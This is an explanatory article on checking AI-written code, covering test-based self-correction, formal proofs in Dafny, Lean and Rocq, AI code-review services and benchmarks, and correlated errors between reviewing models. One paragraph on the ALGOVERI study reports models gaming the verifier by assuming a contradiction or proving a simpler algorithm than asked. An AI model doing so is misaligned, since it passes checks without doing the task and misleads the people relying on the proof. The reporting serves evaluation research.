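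Even imperfect tests are useful while a model is writing code. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, compared ways for three small models to correct their own code. One method generated a new solution whenever the old one failed the tests, up to five attempts. It was the only method that raised accuracy in every setup on HumanEval, by 6 to 26 percentage points. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's accuracy rose from 61% to 87%, but it took 2.4 times as long. Another method generated a new solution whenever the model's internal signals showed uncertainty. It lowered accuracy in every HumanEval setup because it often replaced correct code with incorrect code.

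However, the comparison favours the tests, because the same tests were used to decide when to stop and to check the final answer. This method could therefore hardly lower the score. With the agent's own two tests for the refund window, the method would have stopped at the first attempt and kept the fault.

### Proving the refund window correct

A test checks particular inputs. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that code meets its specification for every input the specification allows. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the refund window could look like this, with dates as whole numbers:

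```dafny
method RefundAllowed(purchased: int, today: int) returns (ok: bool)
  requires purchased <= today
  ensures ok <==> today - purchased + 1 <= 30
{
  ok := today - purchased < 30;
}
```

The `requires` line specifies what the code may assume, here that nobody returns an item before buying it. The `ensures` line specifies what must be true of the result, here that the shop allows the refund exactly when the day number, counting the day of purchase as day 1, is at most 30. The verifier turns the code and these two lines into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any allowed input makes the `ensures` condition false. For the code above, none does. If the agent writes `<= 30` in the last line of code, the proof fails, because the code then allows a refund 30 days after the purchase, which is day 31.

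For longer programs, the verifier needs extra information, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats. In other systems, such as Lean and Rocq, the author writes out more of the proof and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Language models can do much of this work, and their mistakes matter less than usual. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof, so the model has to try again.

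Models' success rates depend heavily on the task. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 existing Dafny programs, averaging about 23 lines, without their specifications and proof hints. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together supplied annotations that the verifier accepted for 51% of the programs on the first attempt and 98% after up to eight rounds of repair.

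In *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models had the harder task of writing both the code and the proof for 77 textbook algorithms. Experts wrote matching specifications for each algorithm in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). The table gives the share of algorithms solved, with the share that the verifier accepted in brackets.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
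| Gemini-3 Flash (15 repair rounds) | 40.3% (55.8%) | 24.7% (26.0%) | 7.8% (9.1%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (8 repair rounds) | 42.9% (49.4%) | 11.7% (14.3%) | 11.7% (23.4%) |

Dafny's solver finds many proof steps by itself, while Lean requires the model to find them. Verus requires the model to handle details of memory as well. The two numbers in each cell differ because a language model read the accepted programs and rejected those that did not do the task. Some told the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others proved a simpler algorithm correct instead of the one in the prompt. A team can forbid such assumptions with a fixed rule, but a simpler algorithm that meets the specification suggests that the specification left something out.

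### Proofs for 123 libraries

Newer models have been used for much larger projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody has to read them, because Rocq's kernel checks them.

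The project avoided the oracle problem by starting from fuzz tests. The libraries already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz, and each harness assumes that the program should not crash. A fuzzer checks this on many inputs, while a proof covers every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 harnesses and any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

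The proofs cover only the parts of a library that the harnesses reach, and they show that results are correct only where a harness contains an assertion about them. They also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Most servers and PCs have x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A separate project has since produced a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

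Bugs can survive in code that a proof does not cover. jmason (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, discusses an experiment in which Claude helped to fuzz a program with proofs in Lean. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A team that relies on this label should therefore find out which property the proof covers, for which inputs and on what model of the machine.

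### When the specification is wrong

A proof is only as good as its specification, and as models make proofs easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the harder part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec* about a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 formalised one of Anthropic's software packages and produced 16 changes that fixed bugs. They argue that the run was an effective way to find bugs but did not establish that the code was correct.

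A specification can be too weak. If the `ensures` line for the refund window used `==>` instead of `<==>`, it would require only that every refund falls within the 30 days, and a function that refuses everybody would satisfy it. Faria and colleagues catch such gaps with tests. When Dafny checks an assertion in a test, it uses only the method's specification, not its code. An assertion that the shop accepts a return on day 30 would fail because the weak specification doesn't guarantee it. The oracle problem remains, however, because somebody has to supply the right assertions.

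A model that writes a specification from the prompt can make the same mistakes as it would in code. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanEval. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications written by the model Qwen3.6-Flash, 5 were correct, but 8 made the same mistake of allowing −1 for any list. A vote among the 30 would pick this wrong specification, which would accept a program that returns −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, where the right answer is position 1.

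Dai and colleagues try to avoid such shared mistakes by having the model write the specification in two different formal languages. A program creates both languages for each task by splitting the model's first ten attempts in two different ways and turning the pieces into vocabulary, so that the model cannot express the same idea with the same structure in both. A solver then checks whether two specifications have the same meaning, and the system accepts only those with a match in the other language.

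To test the idea, the researchers measured how often pairs of wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, this share fell slightly, from 25.23% with one language to 21.88% with two. On LiveCodeBench it fell by nearly half, from 10.07% to 5.72%.

The accepted specifications were still far from reliable. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 50% to 81% of them accepted the right answers and rejected every buggy program in the tests, compared with 28% to 70% for voting. The system accepted a specification for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, and it used 1.4 times as many tokens as voting. Accepting none was often the right decision, though, because the models' first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, respectively. The models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash,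 were small, so larger ones may do better.

A disagreement between two specifications can be useful because it may reveal that the prompt is ambiguous. If one version of the refund rule counts from the day of purchase and another from the day after, a solver can find the case where they differ, which is a return on day 31. The person who handles refunds can then decide which version is right without reading any code or proof.

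## Adding an AI reviewer: how it works, what it finds and what it costs

Rules, tests and proofs can catch the missing ownership check (d) and the refund of the list price (e) only if somebody has thought to look for them. An AI reviewer can look for faults that nobody has listed.

### From the edits to the comments

Anthropic's Code Review, a paid service that the company launched in March 2026, comments on changes on the hosting site GitHub. Anthropic's documentation describes how a review runs:

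1. The review starts when someone submits a change, each time the author pushes (uploads) new edits, or only on request, depending on the team's settings.
2. Several agents receive the edits and the surrounding code, with the full codebase as context. They also read two instruction files, `CLAUDE.md` for the project in general and `REVIEW.md` for reviews only.
3. The agents work in parallel, and each searches for a different kind of fault, such as logic errors or security weaknesses.
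4. A verification step checks every candidate finding against what the code does and drops the ones that don't hold up.
5. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one on the line concerned, with an explanation of how it confirmed the problem.

In the refund function, the agent searching for security weaknesses might notice that the code loads whichever order number the customer sends. This may not be a fault, because the shop could check who owns the order in code that runs before every request. The verification step has to look for such code and keeps the finding only if there is none. Because verification removes mistaken findings, the search agents can report doubtful cases.

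By default the agents look for bugs that would break production and ignore formatting and missing tests.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the system. The agents report at least one finding on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 edited lines, averaging 7.5 findings, and on 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines. Engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

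The 54% is a share of changes, so it doesn't measure what share of faults the system finds. A reviewer that left one plausible remark on every change would reach 100%.

The figure of less than 1% can also understate the false-alarm rate, because it counts only the findings that engineers marked as incorrect. In the current version, they can rate each comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Suppose the agents post 1,000 findings, and engineers fix 600, mark 8 as wrong and ignore the other 392. The share marked incorrect is 0.8%. If 150 of the ignored findings were also wrong, the true false-alarm rate would be 15.8%. It would be higher if some of the 600 fixes changed code that was fine. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a somewhat better measure for GitHub's own AI reviewer, which is whether authors resolve the flagged issues before merging. To measure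 precision properly, a team has to draw a random sample of findings and have someone judge each one.

At launch, an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, and the documentation gave the same figures in October 2026. Larger changes cost more. A team that reviews every push pays each time, so a change with five pushes costs roughly $75 to $125. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports that some developers doubted that teams with many changes could accept the price and the wait.

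### Four benchmarks and what they count as a hit

Four benchmarks from 2026 measure recall, the share of known problems that an AI reviewer finds, using old changes from real projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a collection of bugs that people confirmed and fixed. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the bug reports in SWE-bench and traces each bug back to the change that introduced it. c-CRAB (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, 2026) and *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) take their known problems from comments by human reviewers.

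| Benchmark | Known problems | What counts as a hit | Models or tools tested include | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | 500 bugs found before the merge and 500 found after it | One of the first five findings describes the bug | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.6% (found before), 64.2% (found after) |
| CR-Bench-v2 | 174 bugs found after the merge | Any comment identifies the bug | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini | About 33% |
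| c-CRAB | 234 human review comments | A coding agent that follows the AI review passes a test based on the human comment | Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review | 32.1% (one tool), 41.5% (four tools together) |
| SWE-PRBench | Human comments on 100 changes | An AI comment raises the same issue as a human one | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% |

In every benchmark except c-CRAB, language models decide whether a comment is a hit.

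Human comments are a less definite target than bugs, because people also comment on design and readability, and two good reviewers may mention different things. A tool can also fail a c-CRAB test by finding the same problem as the human reviewer but suggesting a different fix. In one change, for example, a database field could hold at most 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type without that limit, but Claude Code suggested raising it to 400, so the repaired code failed the test. Like 82% of the 234 tests, that one inspects the source code instead of running it. A tool can therefore score low even if its comments are useful. Zhang and colleagues judged 92 of the tools' comments by hand and found 77 useful.

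The age of the models explains a lot of the remaining difference. On the same tasks and with the same tool, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of the CRBugBench bugs, while Opus 5, released about five months later, caught 71.9%. GPT-5-mini was tested on both bug benchmarks. It found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, all of which had escaped the original review, and 33.4% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench. The bugs and set-ups differ, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that CR-Bench-v2 gives lower figures mainly because Pereira and colleagues tested older models.

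Most of Kumar's eight models are older still. Each worked from a single prompt of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens and couldn't look anything up. Given the edits and a summary of them, the models identified 21% to 31% of the human comments, although the abstract gives 15% as the lower end. All eight scored lower when the prompt also included surrounding code and outlines of the tests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes how OpenAI trained its code reviewer, reports that GPT-5 instead caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. The results probably differ because OpenAI's reviewer chose what to open, while a program chose the extra context for Kumar's models and left out whole files that didn't fit.

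An AI reviewer will probably have lower recall on a company's own code than on public projects. Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company, and performance was up to 25.5% lower on these than on the public projects. In the public projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the edits alone, compared with 23% in the private codebases, and this difference explained about a fifth of the performance gap. Reviewers also caught fewer bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and in changes meant to fix another bug.

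None of the four benchmarks shows how many faults a reviewer misses in total, because each includes only problems that people eventually noticed. The known bugs are still a useful check on first impressions. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, so a team that tried it for a week might well be pleased with it, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

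### What a more thorough search costs

A single agent is much cheaper than Anthropic's service. In CRBugBench, a review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took just under 10 minutes on average. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, caught 56% of the bugs for about 60 cents, and GPT-5-mini caught 44% for 13 cents. These prices aren't directly comparable with the $15 to $25 for Anthropic's service, because its customers review different code changes. Anthropic's launch post doesn't give the share of bugs the service catches, so it doesn't show whether the service finds more bugs for the higher price.

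Yang and colleagues tried several ways of buying more recall:

- Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting took it from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost.
- Having GPT-5.6 Sol review each change five times and merge the results added between 4 and 5 percentage points, at more than five times the cost.
- Asking the same model for a more comprehensive list of findings, ranked by severity, added slightly more than that and cost no more than the standard prompt.

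The last method worked because the models rank their findings well. Of the bugs they found, 89% were among their first three findings. But the method did not improve Opus 5's results within the first five findings, probably because Opus 5 already writes longer lists by default. Opus 5 also cost more than expected when it ran inside Claude Code, because it started nine helper agents per review, while Opus 4.8 had started almost none. A team should therefore measure recall and cost again whenever it changes the model.

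Replacing some of the model's choices with ordinary code can save money too. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) presents a review agent from Alibaba that uses such code at three points in the process. With the same model, it scored up to 25.1% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 11.6% for Claude Code, and used between a fifteenth and a fifth as many tokens as general coding agents.

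### Missing a bug in plain view

When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across six leading models in CRBugBench, 95.6% of reviews opened that file, 80.2% reported something about it and 56.2% described the bug itself.

One reason the models miss errors is that they assume what the author wrote is correct. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a condition did the wrong thing, but the description of the change and a comment in the code both stated the intended behaviour. All the models approved the condition. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 took the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

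This matters more for generated code because the agent that writes the code usually also writes the description. If the agent describes the refund function as letting customers "return their own orders", a reviewer may assume that the function checks who owns the order.

Running the code would expose many such claims, but AI reviewers rarely do it. Only 8% of their steps in CRBugBench executed anything, while 75% were reading and searching. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and caught a few bugs that way. On one project it installed the missing development tools, built part of the program and showed that the finished package lacked a library file. A reviewer could confirm or rule out fault (d) in seconds by logging in as one customer and requesting a refund on another customer's order.

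A correct finding helps only if the repair works. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) describes 40 completed runs on 12 GitHub issues, in which models from different providers reviewed and repaired the code. Four runs passed the hidden tests after the review, and all four had already passed before it. The sample is far too small to show that reviews are useless, but a team should check whether its own reviews improve the code.

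### Different findings on every run

An AI reviewer often gives different reports when it checks the same code twice, unlike a static analyser. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude search ten small web applications for security weaknesses, and repeated each search five times with the same prompt. They used 44 findings from Snyk Code, a static analyser that their employer sells, as a reference.

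When a configuration found a weakness on Snyk Code's list, it usually found it in every run. Of 158 such findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. The models' findings outside the list were much less consistent. Of 161, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one. Consistency varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 findings outside the list, 37 of which appeared in only one run, while Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which appeared in at least two.

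However, repetition doesn't prove a finding right. In one application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection in a function that prints the query but never sends it to a database. In another, all 25 runs reported an injection that was missing from Snyk Code's list but was probably real.

The ordinary bugs that an AI reviewer finds also vary from run to run. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), an older benchmark, five runs of the same model had only 27 correctly identified issues in common, and merging several reviews improved the results. A second review may therefore raise new complaints about lines that the first one passed. Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to report only important findings after the first round, so that a one-line fix doesn't lead to many more rounds of comments about style.

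### Why OpenAI chose precision over recall

OpenAI trained its reviewer to stay silent more often. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people will bypass a check that wastes their time, so they accepted a somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. They want the reviewer to post the findings with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

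The refund function can illustrate this with invented figures. An engineer takes 5 minutes to check a comment, and the trust lost to a false alarm counts as another 10 minutes.

| Finding | P(correct) | Cost saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable has an unclear name | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 − 5 − 1 = −4.2 |
| The function crashes on an empty order number | 0.8 | 60 | 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 |
| Anyone can refund anyone's order | 0.2 | 600 | 120 − 5 − 8 = 107 |

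The comment about the name is almost certainly right but not worth posting. The ownership problem is probably a false alarm but is worth posting, because missing a real one would do so much harm. The formula favours precision for minor problems and recall for serious ones, and a single confidence threshold would be wrong for one of them. OpenAI lets teams shift this balance with written instructions.

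A reviewer that grades code during training needs different priorities from a deployed one. Trębacz and colleagues prefer that it catch as many mistakes as possible, because false alarms during training don't take up anyone's attention. It can also have extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the code's author wanted.

At OpenAI, authors change the code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to an edit, compared with 53% on changes by people. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they could miss the same faults. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

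### What developers do with the comments

Developers in 300 open-source projects on GitHub adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, based on 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025.

However, the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, while people made 25,673. Multiplying these totals by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people. Developers also had to deal with roughly 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt, compared with 11,000 from people.

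Adoption is a rough guide to correctness. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if the merged code resembled it, so a correct warning doesn't count if the author fixed the problem in another way. Developers can also adopt bad suggestions, and adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than adopted human suggestions did. Only 928 of the 155,397 conversations that an AI reviewer began were about changes submitted by an agent; the rest were about changes submitted by people.

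Acceptance rates also depend on what a study counts. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) looked at about 31,000 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and found that developers accepted 36.4% of them. OpenAI's 52.7% comes from its engineers using a reviewer that the company tuned for them.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied 3,109 GitHub changes from a dataset of work by coding agents. Among changes whose reviewers only commented, without approving or asking for revisions, maintainers merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. The researchers attribute part of this gap to noise in the AI reviews. They examined 98 abandoned changes that only AI had reviewed, and in 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments dealt with a serious problem.

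That explanation is weak. People may not bother to comment on a change they don't want, so the lack of a human reviewer could be a result of the change being unwanted and not the reason it was abandoned. The study gives no noise figure for merged changes to compare with. It also identified serious comments by keywords, such as words for crashes and security flaws, so it could miss a serious comment about refunds that used none of them. The most frequent "AI reviewer" of the abandoned changes was GitHub's security bot, which posts alerts from static analysers.

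Better evidence on AI reviews of generated code may come soon, because researchers now have many such reviews to study. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million changes by coding agents, of which an AI had reviewed 248,641 (8.8%). The first comment typically arrived within minutes. The data doesn't show whether the comments were right.

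### What the reviewer needs to know for faults (d) and (e)

An AI reviewer can flag fault (d) as a possible problem from general knowledge, because letting users reach other people's records by changing a number is a well-known weakness, called an insecure direct object reference. In Tal and colleagues' experiment, three of the five configurations reported this weakness without any rule, but each did so in only about three to five of 50 runs. The applications may have contained few cases of it, and some of the reports may have been wrong. A reviewer that can read the shop's other code is more likely to catch the fault, because it may read the other functions, all of which check the record's owner.

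Fault (e) is harder to catch because the prompt asked for the price of the item, and `list_price` appears to be that. A reviewer that opens the definition of an order might find a separate field for the price paid and flag a possible error. But the code does what the prompt says, so the verification step has nothing to test the finding against, and a reviewer tuned for precision would probably drop it.

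The most useful comment here would be to ask the author whether a customer who bought the jacket in a sale should get the full price back. AI reviewers seldom ask such questions. When Zhong and colleagues classified review comments on human-written code, 88% of the AI comments named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31% of the human comments.

The shop can supply the missing knowledge in the reviewer's instructions. For Anthropic's system, a `REVIEW.md` file could contain:

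```markdown
- Important: code that loads an order must check that the
  logged-in customer owns it.
- Important: refunds return the price paid, never the list price.
- If the code matches the request but the request is ambiguous,
  ask the author a question.
- Treat the description of the change as a claim. Cite the line
  that makes it true.
- Report at most five minor findings per review.
```

The agents that search for faults and the agents that verify them both receive this file, so the verifying agents can check a reported fault against the rule about prices. Anthropic advises keeping the file short, because a long one weakens the most important rules. A rule that a linter or a test can enforce should go in the linter or test instead.

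## Choosing which model checks which

Written instructions help only if the reviewer reads them correctly, and a model that misread the prompt while writing may misread it again while reviewing. A team can try to avoid this by changing who reviews, and it has five main options:

- In same-session review, the generator rereads its code in the conversation that produced it.
- In fresh-session review, the same model reads the code in a new session, without that conversation.
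- In cross-model review, a different model reads the code.
- Several models can each review the code, and a program merges their findings.
- In repeated rounds, a reviewer goes over the same code again after its first report.

Each option requires at least one more model call. Whether the call is worth the money depends on how many faults it finds that earlier checks missed.

### The chance that two checkers both miss a fault

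If one checker misses a share m1 of the faults, another misses a share m2, and their misses are independent, then together they miss a share m1 × m2. Two such checkers that each miss 40% of the faults would together miss 16%.

Misses are rarely independent, and the correlation ρ measures by how much. To derive the effect, write down for each fault a 1 if the first checker misses it and a 0 if it finds it, then do the same for the second checker. The first column of numbers has an average of m1 and a standard deviation of √(m1(1 − m1)), and the second column follows the same pattern. Multiplying the two columns gives a 1 only where both checkers miss, so the average of the products is the chance of a joint miss. Correlation is, by definition, the amount by which this average exceeds m1 × m2, divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

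P(both miss) = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

For m1 = m2 = 0.4, the square root is 0.24:

| ρ | Both miss | Faults that only the second checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

If two checkers each miss a share m of errors and their misses have correlation ρ, the second checker catches an additional m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) of all errors. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the second checker's gain compared with no correlation.

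The formula also covers a generator that tests its own work, because the generator is then the first checker. Of every 100 faults, 40 get past the generator's tests, and at ρ = 0.5 the reviewer misses 28 of those 40. A reviewer that misses 40% of faults in general therefore misses 70% of the ones it receives.

Two checkers can have correlated misses even if they have nothing in common. Suppose half of the faults are easy and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 70%. Each checker then misses 40% overall. If the checkers are independent on every fault, 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones get past both. That is 25% of all faults, and ρ is about 0.38. Fault (e) is an extreme case, because every reviewer lacks the same fact about the shop.

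### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same requirements. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255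 inputs. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs.

The common faults appeared at both universities, so the students' backgrounds don't explain the overlap. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second explanation matters for AI review because an AI reviewer usually reads code that has already passed its tests.

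*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents and 23 models. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agents gave little protection against shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs (a correlation of ρ = 1). Many of the programs used the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

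Majority votes among three programs still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that drop came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Trios whose members shared a fault failed on up to 419 inputs.

### Correlated errors across language models

The best evidence on shared errors across a wide range of models comes from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

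Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different company. But more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even across companies, so two leading models from different companies may share more errors than expected. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It overrated models from its own company by more.

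These figures can't be used as ρ in the formula because they only describe cases where both models were wrong. Code also has no list of four answers to choose from, so two wrong models have more ways to differ.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the stronger a generator was, the fewer of its errors AI judges caught. They had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and logic, and then judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot than the contradictions weak models often produce. Qwen3-32B and its judge come from the same developer, which may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

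A better judge did not fully make up for this. GPT-4o's lead over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank when the generator was strong, because both judges missed most of the errors. None of these tasks involved code and all the models are old, but the explanation is not specific to maths.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 reviewing each other

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that review helps most when a stronger model checks a weaker model's work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found the same pattern in code. They gave 116 medium and hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. In the table, "fixed" means that a failing draft passed the hidden tests after review, and "broken" means that a passing draft failed them after review.

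| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Fixed | Broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.226 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.389 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.382 | 118 s |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.190 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.312 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.443 | 112 s |

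Claude's review raised the share of tasks GPT-5.5 solved by 18 percentage points, but Claude alone was faster than this pair and solved two more tasks at about half the cost. A team that could use either model had no reason to pay for the pairing. GPT-5.5 reviewing its own code was the only setup with a reviewer that was faster than Claude alone. It took 18 seconds less per task, but its solve rate was 7 percentage points lower.

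Self-review helped GPT-5.5 but made no difference for Claude. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude already checks its work while writing, since it spent more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on a first draft. If so, self-review helped GPT-5.5 partly by giving it thinking time that its first pass lacked. A single attempt at GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting would have been a useful comparison, but the experiment used the setting below it.

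The reverse pairing did harm because the reviewers could not run the code and had to return a complete program, either the draft or a new version. When GPT-5.5 was unsure of Claude's draft, it tended to write a new program. In one task, it replaced a working method of finding medians with one that failed.

Tests would have prevented much of this damage. With a perfect test to choose between the draft and the reviewer's version on every task, both cross-model orders would have solved 109 of the 116 tasks. Claude reviewing itself would also have solved 109, so even with this safeguard, adding GPT-5.5 to Claude's work had no advantage over adding a second Claude session. Real tests are imperfect, but a team can at least reject any reviewer's rewrite that fails a test the draft passed.

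Some of the fixes had little to do with reviewing. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading GPT-5.5's solution, which a few lines of ordinary code could have done. The sample is also small. The 8.6-point loss from GPT-5.5's review is just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046), and the difference between the two cross-model orders is not significant (p = 0.14). The experiment tested one pair of models, both of which now have successors, on short programs with clear right answers.

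### Ten newer models that could run tests

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested newer models on real Python projects and let the reviewers write and run tests. Ten models each supplied 109 wrong implementations, paired with 109 correct ones of the same requests. Every model then judged all 2,180, without knowing who had written them. These are the results for five of the reviewers:

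| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected the most wrong code (60%), but it also rejected 58% of the correct code, so its verdict carried almost no information. Opus 5.5 was the best at distinguishing correct code from wrong code, but it still accepted most of the wrong code.

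Opus 5 does far worse here than on CRBugBench, where it caught 72% of the known bugs. One likely reason is that the agents had tested their code before submitting it, so the reviewers received only the faults those tests had missed, as in the 70% example above. Cuadron and Gupta also asked for a single verdict, whereas CRBugBench allowed five findings, and it is easier to list a real fault among several suspicions than to decide that the code is wrong.

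Running tests hardly helped. The reviewers' tests ran in at least 94% of the reviews, but even Opus 5.5's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 13% of the pairs. Like a generator's tests, a reviewer's tests can repeat a misreading.

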